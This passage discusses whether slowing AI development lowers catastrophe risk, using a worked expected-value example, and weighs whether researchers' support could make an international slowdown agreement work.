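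Evidence that AI is more dangerous does not by itself make slowing down a better idea. Suppose a slowdown has a 10 per cent chance of working and cutting the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If it fails, it hands the lead to a less careful rival and raises the risk by 2 points. On average, trying it raises the risk by 0.8 points. If AI is twice as dangerous and both effects double, trying it raises the risk by 1.6 points, which makes it a worse idea. If instead the effects stay at their original size and the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, trying it lowers the risk by 1.6 points.

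The case for slowing down depends on whether an agreement would work, which depends mostly on how governments and rival companies behave. AI researchers have no special expertise on that, but their support could make an agreement more likely to work. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies can all see that the others want to slow down. A reader of thezvi's post doubted that this would be enough, and compared the signatories to the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons but had little political influence, even though their profession had built the bomb.
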